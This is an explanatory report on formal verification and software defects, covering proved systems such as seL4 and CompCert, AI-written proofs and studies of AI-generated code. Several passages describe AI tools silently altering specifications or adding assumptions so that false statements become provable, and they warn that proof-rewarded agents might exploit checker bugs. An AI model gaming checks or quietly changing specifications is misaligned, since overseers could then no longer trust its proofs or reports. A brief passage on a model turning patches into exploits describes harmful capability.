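Repairing defects is now often slower than finding them. Firefox's engineers spend 27 percent of their effort on security fixes, up from about 10 percent a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Repairs can also introduce defects. If one in seven were faulty, as in the old data that Hatton cites, April's 423 fixes would have added about 60 new defects, although Mozilla's tests probably catch many of them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned in November that the large number of newly found flaws could cause more outages if companies handle them badly.

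Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes using AI to find bugs in Chrome, sort reports and write fixes. But SC Media quotes Anthropic as saying that small teams or volunteers without dedicated security staff maintain many of the affected projects. Even a known bug can stay in the code for a long time. Around 178 problems similar to the one in the Rust compiler were still open in December.

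Firefox is open source, so attackers can read the code for a repair and learn from it before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 to develop and needed only one click from the victim.

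## How widely was formal verification used before AI, and did it work?

Before AI models could write proofs, formal verification covered only a tiny share of the world's software, although that share included encryption code in Firefox and the Linux kernel. Where people used it, it mostly worked. When testers searched proved software for defects, nearly all the defects they found were in the unproved code around the proved code, or in the specification. The main obstacle was the amount of work required. Proving 7,500 lines of one small operating system took about 20 person-years.

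### How a proof about a program works

Take a function that should return the larger of two whole numbers, a and b:

*If a > b, return a. Otherwise, return b.*

Its specification sets three conditions on the result, r:

- r ≥ a
- r ≥ b
- r = a or r = b

A proof tool follows each path through the code and works out what must be true at the end of it. On the first path, a > b and r = a. The conditions become a ≥ a, a ≥ b, and "a = a or a = b", which all follow. On the second path, a > b is false, so a ≤ b, and r = b. The conditions become b ≥ a, b ≥ b, and "b = a or b = b", which also follow. These are the only two paths, so the function meets its specification for every pair of numbers. Checking every pair of 64-bit numbers by testing would take 3.4 × 10³⁸ tests.

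If the programmer forgets the third condition, a function that always returns the largest number the machine can store would satisfy the specification, because that number is at least as large as a and b. If the programmer writes only the third condition, a valid proof could likewise show that a function that always returns a meets the specification.

A proof also depends on its model of the machine. Floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions, include a value called "not a number", and every ≥ or > comparison with it is false. If a is 5 and b is "not a number", the function returns b, and the first condition fails. The proof is still correct for whole numbers, but it doesn't cover programs that call the function with anything else.

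Loops make proofs much harder, because a program may repeat a loop any number of times. To prove that a loop finds the largest number in a list, someone has to supply an invariant, which is a statement that stays true on every pass. In this case, the invariant is that after k items, the stored value is the largest of the first k. The tool then checks that the invariant holds at the start and that each pass preserves it. In an operating system, invariants describe how all the internal tables relate to each other, and every operation has to preserve all of them.

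### seL4, CompCert and Project Everest

seL4 is a microkernel, a small core that controls memory and the processor and leaves everything else, including drivers, to ordinary programs. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind it, gives its size as 8,700 lines of C, of which the original proof covered 7,500. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line of C, and people wrote all of it by hand.

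*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the two stages of the seL4 proof. The team first proved that a detailed design matched an abstract specification of what each operation should do. This took 8 person-years, with 80 percent of the effort going into invariants. They then proved that the C code matched the design, which took less than three person-years. The seL4 project dates the end of the proof to 29 July 2009, when the team removed the last "sorry", a marker that makes the proof tool accept a claim without proof.

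Later proofs showed that seL4 can stop programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission. Another proof checked the compiled machine code against the C code, so the guarantees no longer depended on the compiler being correct. They still depended on the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code.

CompCert is a compiler that translates C into machine instructions. Its proof establishes that any translation it produces behaves as the original program does, provided the original never does anything to which the C standard gives no meaning (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*). The translation therefore keeps any bugs in the original. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines, while *How Could Formal Verification Help with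 Cyber Resilience?* puts it at 6 person-years. The larger figure may include later extensions.

Project Everest was bigger than either. Microsoft Research started it in 2016 with the French institute INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University, to build replacements, proved correct, for the software that secures web connections. By 2025 it had about 1.3 million lines of source text (Project Everest Team, 2025, *Project Everest*). An automatic solver handled most of the reasoning, and rechecking everything took about two hours. The 245,000 lines of source in the project's cryptographic library, HACL*, produced 135,000 lines of C and assembly code. Some of the library's routines were the fastest available at the time, proved or not.

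Firefox, Linux, Python and the WireGuard private-network software adopted code from Everest. Since 2021, a proved program from the project has checked the outer headers of every message that passes through the virtual networks of Microsoft's Azure cloud. But the team did not reach its original goal. It never finished the proof for the "handshake" in which two computers agree on their keys, and it dropped the top layer of web security.

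### Trains, aircraft and cloud services

The rail industry adopted formal verification earlier than most. When Paris opened its driverless Métro line 14 in 1998, the line's safety software included about 86,000 lines of code that engineers had derived from a specification in small steps, proving each step correct. They reported finding no bugs in that code after the proofs were finished, in testing or in service.

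Airbus got a narrower guarantee with much less work. In 2003 an analysis tool called Astrée proved that the 132,000 lines of C in the A340's primary flight-control software could not divide by zero, overrun an array or make similar errors. The analysis took under an hour and a half on one PC. The absence of such errors is a weak specification, though, since a program that steered the aircraft the wrong way could satisfy it.

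Amazon Web Services started with designs, and from 2011 its engineers described parts of their systems in a formal language so that a tool could try every possible sequence of events in a small model. For the database DynamoDB, the tool found a sequence of 35 steps that could lose data, which reviews and tests had missed. Checking a design doesn't show that the code follows it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that the work also gave Amazon's engineers the confidence to attempt risky optimisations. Formal verification therefore sometimes made software faster.

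Amazon now has an automated reasoning group. One of its members co-wrote *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues) with specialists from the railway firm CLEARSY and from ASML, which makes machines for chip factories.

### Does proved code have fewer defects?

Compilers provide the best comparison, because one tool could search all of them for bugs in the same way. That tool, Csmith, from the University of Utah, generates random C programs. Researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they tested eleven compilers, found bugs in every one, and reported 325 in total.

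Six similar bugs in CompCert were in the part that first reads the C program, which had no proof. One made a comparison come out as if −1 were greater than 1. Two more bugs came from the model of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of numbers inside an instruction. These did no harm because the next tool in the chain rejected the faulty instructions. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the part that reads the program. In about six years of processor time, Csmith found no wrong translations in the new version, whereas it had found errors in the optimising stages of all ten other compilers.

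CompCert may still have had such errors, because a random tester stops finding bugs once it has found the kinds it can reach (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020). After Csmith stopped finding bugs in two popular compilers, other methods found many more. CompCert also attempts fewer optimisations than its rivals, which leaves less room for mistakes. But these two factors can hardly explain a difference between none and hundreds.

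A study of distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data, had a similar result. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three formally verified research prototypes. They found 16, several of them serious. In one system, the unproved code that received messages was written as if each request would arrive in one piece, and a request that arrived in two could crash the server. Three of the bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could make a tool accept an incorrect program. They found no bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers agree, although they looked specifically for them and mature unproved systems have many such bugs.

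HACL* has the longest record in service. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, one of its creators, gives its history in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). In nine years, the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unproved C code that connects the library to different kinds of computer, which is about 1,800 lines, or little more than 1 percent of the code.

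| Software | Defects in proved code | In specifications or the machine model | In unproved code or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, tested with Csmith | 0 | 2 | 6, plus a few crashes |
| Three distributed systems | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| HACL*, 2017–2026 | 0 | 2 | several |

The zeros in all three rows are strong evidence that the proofs were the main reason no defects were found in the proved code. People who attempt proofs are probably more careful than average and choose small, clean programs, which could explain why a proved system has fewer defects than an ordinary one. But the same teams wrote the proved and unproved parts of each system, so this can't explain why the defects fall outside the proof. The unproved code may, however, be harder to get right, because it deals with networks, discs and unusual processors.

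The seL4 team also recorded how many defects the proof found. Students using the kernel in projects and programmers adapting it to a second kind of processor had already found 16 in the C code. The second stage of the proof then found 144 more, or about 17 per thousand lines. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the design, but these could often have crashed the kernel or let in an attacker. Nobody had tested the code as thoroughly as a commercial product, so the nine-to-one ratio probably overstates the proof's advantage over testing. Still, Klein and colleagues were surprised at how many simple mistakes remained in the design, which had been tested more thoroughly than the code.

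The proof tools themselves seem to be a minor risk. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof assistant used to verify CompCert. They think a programmer is highly unlikely to trigger one by accident in a way that hides a real error.

### The dispute over libcrux

A public argument in 2026 was mostly about what the word "verified" covers. Libcrux is a cryptographic library from Cryspen, a company Bhargavan co-founded. It implements two new standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

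In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on two machines. *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), from the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi's security firm Symbolic Software, traces this to substitute code for processors that lack a certain instruction. The substitute passed the wrong arguments and corrupted a calculation on which both standards depend. GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa* confirms that this code was unverified. Symbolic Software listed five further defects in Cryspen's libraries. One was a message counter that could return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, making the program reuse values that encryption must never repeat.

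Bhargavan replied that the proofs covered only certain modules, listed in Cryspen's documentation, and that the known bugs were outside them. Bhargavan admitted introducing the bug Valsorda found, but said nobody had yet found one in the verified code.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reported three errors. Two were in the specification of ML-KEM, including a formula that used the wrong rounding constant and could turn an input of zero into 832. The third was a supposed theorem that certain 12-bit values (up to 4,095) would always fit into a single bit. The code that customers ran was correct in all three places.

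The checker missed these errors because Cryspen's default build settings made it accept the relevant modules without checking them, much like a "sorry" in seL4. Symbolic Software found no automatic process that ever ran the full check. Yet Cryspen's status table listed the modules as fully proved.

Symbolic Software seems mistaken in arguing that complete proofs would only have shown that the code matched a wrong definition. The code was right and the definition wrong, so an attempt to prove that they agreed would have failed and exposed the error. The problem was that nobody had finished the proofs, which reflects worse on the documentation than on the method.

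Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) describes a fourth error, which is harder to excuse. One of the axioms, the statements that a checker accepts without proof, gave a wrong rule for multiplication. A false axiom can make anything provable, so proofs that rely on one are worthless even if a checker approves every step.

Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unproved code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. None of the thirteen is a wrong result from code with a complete proof, so they don't contradict Bhargavan's narrow claim. But a customer who read "verified" couldn't easily tell that the verification left out the message counter, or that some of the proofs had never been run. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in a verified library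 from Amazon, and large differences in how the two projects documented and rechecked their proofs. In a post that April, the computer scientist John Regehr (2026) wrote that the core problem with formal verification is working out what somebody has proved and whether it has anything to do with what you care about.

### How much software had a proof

Nobody seems to have measured what share of the world's software has been formally verified. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) put 30 questions to 130 prominent specialists in the field, so the answers can't show how many other programmers use formal methods.

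Line counts give some sense of scale. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines, and HACL*, one of the largest bodies of proved code in use, is a third of one percent of that size. CompCert and seL4 have been used in a few safety-critical products. An older relative of seL4 has run in billions of devices, but it was not formally verified.

The total also depends on what counts as a proof. When the Rust compiler accepts an ordinary program, it has in effect checked a small proof of memory safety. If that counts, millions of lines of code had been proved memory-safe, but proofs that a program does what it should remained rare.

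### Why cost kept it small

Proof was cheap for customers who already paid for the highest assurance. Klein and colleagues put the cost of seL4, including its proof, at $362 per line. The industry's rule of thumb was $1,000 per line for software at the second-highest level of a common security certificate, which demands less than seL4's proof provides. But very few customers paid for that much assurance, and for everyone else a proof multiplied the cost of development. Writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years, and proving it brought the total to 22.7. About 9 of those went into tools that others could reuse, and the team estimated that a similar kernel would take 8 person-years, twice the usual effort for ordinary software of that size.

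Changes to the seL4 kernel required further proof work. A small local optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to prove. One new feature touched less than 5 percent of the code but broke invariants throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. A company that updates its product every week could not have worked this way. However, the seL4 team no longer had to fix bugs in the proved code.

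Large programs looked hopeless. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* infers from data on seL4 and related projects that effort grows with the square of code size. If a program of L lines takes P person-years to prove, one of n lines then takes

P × (n/L)²

If verifying 10,000 lines takes 8 person-years and effort grows with the square of code size, verifying Linux, at about 40 million lines, would take 128 million person-years. If effort grew only in proportion to size, it would take 32,000 person-years, more than four times the 7,500 that one 2008 estimate gives for writing the kernel.

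The square law is probably too pessimistic for some software. Scaled up from the 20 person-years that seL4 actually took, it predicts about 3,600 person-years for the 135,000 lines of HACL*. Everest, the project that produced HACL*, began with 25 people, many of them part-time, and even a hundred people working full-time for nine years would have supplied only 900. Everest's tools generated many variants of a routine from a single proof. Cryptographic routines also hardly interact, so proving one rarely affects the proofs of the others, whereas in a microkernel almost everything depends on everything else. Linux probably lies between the two.

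Formal verification faced obstacles besides money. *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* asked 31 people at nine organisations in American aerospace, including Boeing and NASA, what hindered adoption. They most often named education, tools, and the industrial environment, such as contracts, schedules and changes of staff. Verified software also had to fit into existing products. Few people used Everest's implementation of the web's security protocol, partly because programmers would have had to rewrite their applications to call it. Single verified routines that could be added to existing libraries spread widely. For free software, the maintainers would have borne most of the cost of a proof, while everyone who used the code would have benefited.

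## Can AI make proof of correctness routine?

AI has made proofs about programs far less work to write. Proofs of one simple property, that a program does not crash, are close to routine. In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal verification company Theorem published proofs of this kind for code in 123 open-source libraries. Two researchers at MIT used AI agents to verify a small operating system kernel in 102 days. Deciding what to prove is still hard. When AI models write the specification too, they often misdescribe the program or leave out what people wanted from it.

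### From fuzz tests to theorems

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library, for example as input to an XML parser.

A test like this is almost a theorem already. The fuzzer checks that the program survives the inputs it happens to try, and the theorem covers all of them:

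*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally.*

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (a check that programmers have written into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a negligible fraction of them.

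OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes the procedure. The team compiled the code for RISC-V, an open processor standard with a fairly small instruction set. Software turned each fuzz test into a formal specification. Claude then wrote a proof that the machine code met the specification, and Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked every step. Because the proof is about the machine code, it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

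If the program has a bug that can make it crash, the theorem is false and no valid proof exists. Suppose a program reads a number n from its input and copies n characters into a space for 16. To prove the copy safe, Claude has to show that n is at most 16, but nothing in the program guarantees that. The failed step also suggests an input that would cause an overflow, such as n = 17. Once somebody adds a line that rejects larger values, the proof can succeed.

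OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. People still need to check such fixes, because a change can prevent crashes and still break the program, for example by making a parser reject every input.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs come to about 180 million lines. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines of proof per instruction. Nobody will read most of this text. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that nobody needs to, which is why proof suits AI so well. If a model invents a bad step, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program, so people need to trust only a small amount of code.

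That argument works well for honest mistakes. It is weaker for a model that has learned in training to get proofs accepted by any means, because it might find and exploit a bug in the checker. Monniaux and Boulmé thought a programmer was highly unlikely to trigger a bug in Coq by accident, but that judgment doesn't cover an AI agent that makes millions of attempts. Checking important theorems with two unrelated proof assistants would reduce the risk.

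### What the no-crash proofs leave out

Not crashing is a weak requirement, because a library that calculates every date wrongly can still meet it. Most of the logic bugs that Anthropic later studied could also exist in a program proven not to crash.

The proofs cover 239 entry points, or about two per library. They do not cover functions that the tests never call, programs that run several threads at once, libraries that a program loads only when it starts, or hardware faults.

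The proofs are about machine code, so they don't carry over to the versions of these libraries that most people use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different standard C library called glibc. The repairs to the source code do carry over to those versions.

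Leip's team at the security firm Zellic has started on the x86 version of the problem, which is considerably harder. In the simple library that Anthropic used on RISC-V, the routine that compares two pieces of text is 14 instructions long. The glibc routine for the processor that Zellic chose is 316 instructions long, with 45 jumps. After about six weeks of work with AI models, the team published a proof that covers complete runs of a program on x86 Linux, from start-up to exit. The proof assumes one exact model of processor, and the theorem still holds if the program crashes during start-up, before its own code begins. The result is early, but six weeks is very little time for a proof this detailed.

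### Proofs that programs do the right thing

Several projects have gone beyond crashes. Anthropic's team also used Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. According to de Moura, the chief architect of the proof assistant Lean, a general-purpose AI with no special training in proof translated the zlib library from C into Lean and proved the result correct. One of the main theorems about this version, lean-zip, is short. For any data d under one gigabyte,

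decompress(compress(d)) = d

Two functions that left the data unchanged would satisfy this equation without compressing anything. The theorem is useful because lean-zip also passed the original library's tests, which those two functions would fail.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test in which a Claude agent was given lean-zip's code without its theorems or documentation, so that it wouldn't know the software had been proved correct. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two flaws outside the proof.

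One was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. The stated size of a 156-byte file's contents could be several exabytes, and the program would run out of memory trying to make room for them. The other was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program needs to run. When a program requests n bytes, the runtime adds 24 for its own records. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then sets aside only 23 bytes, and the program can write far past the end of them. As with CompCert, the flaws were in code that the proof either didn't cover or assumed was correct.

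The most impressive result for a complete system is the verification of MIT's xv6 kernel in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026). xv6 is a teaching system of 6,657 lines that runs on several processor cores and includes a file system. Its programmers did not design it with proof in mind. The top-level theorem limits what can appear on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", for instance, the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem holds however the cores interleave their work, and even if the power fails and the machine restarts.

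The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with 27 for seL4. The attempt exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it. If the two researchers worked on nothing else, the work took a little over half a person-year, whereas proving seL4 took about 20. Part of that difference comes from much better methods for reasoning about concurrent programs, which researchers had developed in the meantime. The two researchers also had to guide the agents closely. They designed the framework and its main layers, and their prompts totaled about three times the length of their paper.

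The xv6 theorem has gaps that seL4's later proofs don't have. It doesn't prove that one program's data stays hidden from another. It also doesn't require the system to make progress, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it prints.

Google DeepMind applied a similar approach to the library behind Signal, a widely used messaging app. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the library as compiled for ARM processors, including that somebody who steals a key today can't use it to read past messages. The work took four weeks, according to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026). It covers one-to-one conversations, but not group chats, the phone apps, key generation, or leaks through timing or power use. EconoTimes'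 *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the proofs are about a small test program built around the library, not the whole library.

Maintaining proofs, one of the main difficulties with seL4, may also be getting easier. At Microsoft, programmers are rewriting the company's main cryptographic library, SymCrypt, in Rust, and a tool translates their code into Lean for verification. Lean (2026) quotes Son Ho of the SymCrypt team as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Cryptographic routines are close to the best case for verification, because they are short and mathematicians have already defined what they should compute.

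Google described its method as computationally demanding. VPNLab.io quotes Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, as saying there is "a long distance to go" before it could cover all the world's software.

### Does the model match the code?

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from certain definitions, but not that the definitions describe the real program or that the theorem is the one people wanted proved. Tolmach and Klaus describe both problems in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services and so benefits if verification needs experts, but most of their evidence comes from other people's research.

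The first problem arises when an AI model reads a program and writes its own version in a language such as Lean. That version is only the model's interpretation of the program. It might omit the code that handles a full disc, for example, and every proof about the version would still succeed.

SysMoBench, a benchmark, measures how often this happens by having AI models describe real systems in TLA+, a formal language for systems in which many things happen at once. When asked to describe etcd, a database whose copies stay consistent by a method called Raft, Claude returned more or less the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which was valid TLA+ but had little to do with etcd's code. In an AI model's description of another system, ZooKeeper, a server that switched its vote from A to B had both votes recorded, whereas the real program overwrites the first. Across the leading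 models, the descriptions scored almost 100 percent for syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the code.

Such descriptions can still help people find bugs. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's programs into Lean and got 16 sets of repairs from a few short prompts. Anyone can confirm a bug found this way by running the program. But if the translation turns up no more bugs, that is poor evidence that none are left.

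Careful testing makes a translation more trustworthy. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Opus 5.5 copy functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean, line by line. They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. One function counts the numbers in a range, using C arithmetic that wraps round past 2⁶⁴. Their copy wraps round too, because ordinary whole numbers, though simpler to reason about, would have made it wrong for very large ranges. A second agent had to approve each function. By November it had accepted 4,071, and about 16 percent of the interpreter was complete. The work led to 418 bug reports, of which about 55 describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

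Tests on tens of thousands of inputs can miss rare differences. Mechanical translation is safer because its mistakes are systematic, so correcting the translator once fixes a mistake in every program it handles. Much of the appeal of proofs about machine code is that they avoid translating the program, but they still need a model of the processor. The Ethereum Foundation lists the components that one of its verification projects relies on without proof, including the official RISC-V model and the tool that converts it into Lean. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the model and another in the tool. These bugs didn't necessarily affect the Ethereum proofs, but they show that such components can contain mistakes even when many experts use them.

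### Does the specification match the intent?

The second problem would remain even if every translation were perfect. FaithformBench, another benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus describe, tests it by giving AI models false statements to formalise. One of these is

*3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51*

If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. A faithful formal version of the claim, with its wrong answer, would be false, so nobody could prove it. But one AI tool added the assumption that x is a natural number. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9 and so on, so 3^x can't equal 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became a theorem, and a checker would rightly accept a proof of it.

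Every specially trained tool in the study sometimes repaired false statements in this way without mentioning it, and the tools that were best at formalising true statements did it most. This is worrying for software, because a specification is most valuable when the program is wrong. A tool that quietly changes the specification until a proof works will hide the bug the proof should have exposed. Tolmach and Klaus note that rewarding an agent for finishing proofs gives it a reason to change the specification.

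In a separate study of graduate-level mathematics, an agent wrote Lean statements, of which 89.5 percent compiled but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. If both figures refer to the whole set, about a third of the statements that compiled meant something different from the original, which the compiler cannot detect.

Researchers have found similar faults in specifications that AI models wrote for Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct. Some left out conditions on the input, some accepted wrong outputs and others rejected correct ones. For a routine that looks up a name in an alphabetical list, a specification could omit the requirement that the list is in order, accept the answer "not found" for a name that is there, or require the first of two identical entries when either would do. Only the second mistake would let a faulty program pass. The other two are less dangerous,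 because a correct program would fail and somebody would probably investigate. They become dangerous if an agent changes the correct program to match the faulty specification.

AI models that judged the Verus specifications missed a quarter of the faults. If a second model independently missed a quarter, about 6 percent of the faults would get past both. But two similar models are likely to misread the same sentence, so the real figure would be higher.

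The same worry applies when an agent does the whole job. In one experiment, an agent was given requirements and, without further human help, built an interpreter for the 47 basic RISC-V instructions, with machine-checked proofs of its core logic. The agent wrote both the specifications and the code, so if it misunderstood a requirement, both could contain the same mistake and the proof would not expose it. People can check the interpreter against RISC-V's official definition, but most software has no such definition.

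### Is the specification now the bottleneck?

Tolmach and Klaus think the difficulty has moved from constructing proofs to choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. For a queue shared by several parts of a program, for example, somebody must decide whether items have to leave in the order they arrived, whether the program may run out of memory, and which operations can happen at the same time. The successful projects support this view, since in each one people had already settled most such questions or spent considerable effort on them.

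| Subject of the proof | What it establishes | Where the specification came from |
|---|---|---|
| 239 library tests | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | Existing fuzz tests |
| Linux's zlib code | Agreement with the zlib format | A published standard |
| xv6 | Certain commands print only permitted output | Two operating-systems researchers, with AI help |
| Signal's library | Ten security properties | Researchers and AI models, with human review of every specification |

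The first row shows why Anthropic's project could cover so many libraries. Claude didn't choose the theorems, so it couldn't make them easier, and nobody had to think about what each library was for. Proving that the same 123 libraries give correct answers would require at least 123 different specifications, some of them long.

Kleppmann also expected specifications to become the main difficulty, but considered them much quicker to write than proofs. The Signal project fits this, as it has about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor definitions for 6.5 million lines of proof. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reader would need about 130 hours to read the trusted part and more than 30,000 to read the proofs. Much of the trusted part describes the ARM processor, and other projects can reuse that description.

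It is better to compare the specification with the program, because people would review the program if there were no proof. Reviewing the specification instead saves a lot of work when a simple requirement has a complicated solution. A specification for sorting needs only to require that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, however elaborate the program is. If the program is mostly a long list of decisions, there is less work to save. Andrews and Zhang point out that Python has no precise written definition beyond what its standard interpreter does, and a full specification of Python's behaviour might be nearly as long as the interpreter. Tax software is probably similar.

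Specifications can also be tested, sometimes easily. Asking the tool for one value of x that satisfies the assumption is enough to catch the error with 3^x = 5. Another good test is to put a known bug back into the program. If the proof still goes through, the specification is too weak. DeepMind's team restored two old bugs to a copy of Signal's code, and the agents proved both versions insecure. Anthropic's team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both a verified interpreter for part of Python and the standard interpreter. The results matched in 99.95 percent of cases, and OpenNET reports that the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

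These replies make the problem look manageable for small pieces of software with a clear purpose, such as compression, encryption and the core of an operating system. Even there, people should approve the specification before an agent starts on the proof, and the agent should not be able to change it afterwards. DeepMind's system accepts proofs only against the approved version.

Human review is also fallible, and specialists made mistakes in the specifications of both HACL* and libcrux. Trying to prove that the code meets its specification will expose such a mistake if the code is right, but not if the code contains the same mistake, as it did in Boeing's MCAS.

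## Is code written by AI more defective than code written by people?

In the most recent direct comparison, AI code had about as many apparent defects as human code but more security weaknesses. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared functions written by Claude Opus 4.8 with human functions for the same 600 tasks. Static analysis raised 933 warnings about Claude's code and 947 about the human code. It found possible security weaknesses in 30 percent of Claude's functions and 23 percent of the human ones.

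Results from other studies range from AI code that looks cleaner than human code to AI code that looks very insecure. Much of the difference comes from which code the researchers examined and what they counted. None of the studies measured how often the code fails in use.

### How the studies differ

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) and *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) checked programs that AI models wrote for the studies. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined AI code that people had already accepted into projects on GitHub. Improta and colleagues took human-written functions from GitHub and had AI models write their own versions from the same descriptions.

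| Study | AI models | Code examined | Human comparison | What counted as a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blain and Noiseux | Seven, from 2024 and 2025 | 3,500 answers to 500 prompts | None | Vulnerabilities found by their own detector |
| Surikov | Four Claude models, from 2025 and 2026 | Answers to 26 prompts, 20 per prompt from each model | None | Security warnings from two tools |
| Improta and colleagues, main study | Three per language, from 2023 to 2025 | 787,562 tasks in Python, Java and C | The original function for each task | Static analysis warnings |
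| Improta and colleagues, follow-up | Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026 | 600 difficult tasks | The original function for each task | The same warnings |
| Mao and colleagues | 11 tools, including ChatGPT, up to the end of 2025 | 36,855 functions and similar units, and 7,471 files | Earlier code from the same projects | Alerts from one tool, CodeQL |
| Liu and colleagues | Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin, up to early 2026 | 302,579 sets of changes | None | Warnings that each set of changes added |

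### Answers to security prompts

The most alarming figure comes from Blain and Noiseux, who found at least one vulnerability in 55.8 percent of the programs written by seven models. The rate ranged from 48.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4 percent for GPT-4o. The other models were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout. All seven were old by late 2026, and several were cheap even when new.

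The prompts asked for ordinary programs in five areas where security mistakes are easy to make. Arithmetic with whole numbers was the worst area, with 87 percent of the programs vulnerable. In one common mistake, a C function requests 4n bytes of memory to store n four-byte numbers. If the computer keeps only 32 bits of the product and n is 2³⁰ + 1, the product wraps round to 4, so the function has room for one number but may write about a billion. An automatic solver found inputs that trigger the fault in 1,055 cases, which Blain and Noiseux describe as formally proven.

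These proofs, like any proof about a program, depend on a model of the machine. On most of today's computers the product would have 64 bits, so the same n would only make the program request 4.3 GB of memory. An attacker also has to be able to choose n to exploit the flaw. Blain and Noiseux confirmed six of seven hand-picked vulnerabilities by running the code, so some of the danger is real, but we can't tell how much from a sample chosen that way.

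Blain and Noiseux also founded the company that makes the detector, and they did not run it on human code. They suggest that the models leave out the check on n because they learned from C code on the internet, most of which lacks it. Human programmers might therefore have done just as badly.

Surikov ran a similar test on newer models, asking for Python programs with prompts from a standard collection built around known weaknesses. The share of programs with no warnings was 54 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 47 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 35 percent for Sonnet 5 and 31 percent for Haiku 4.5.

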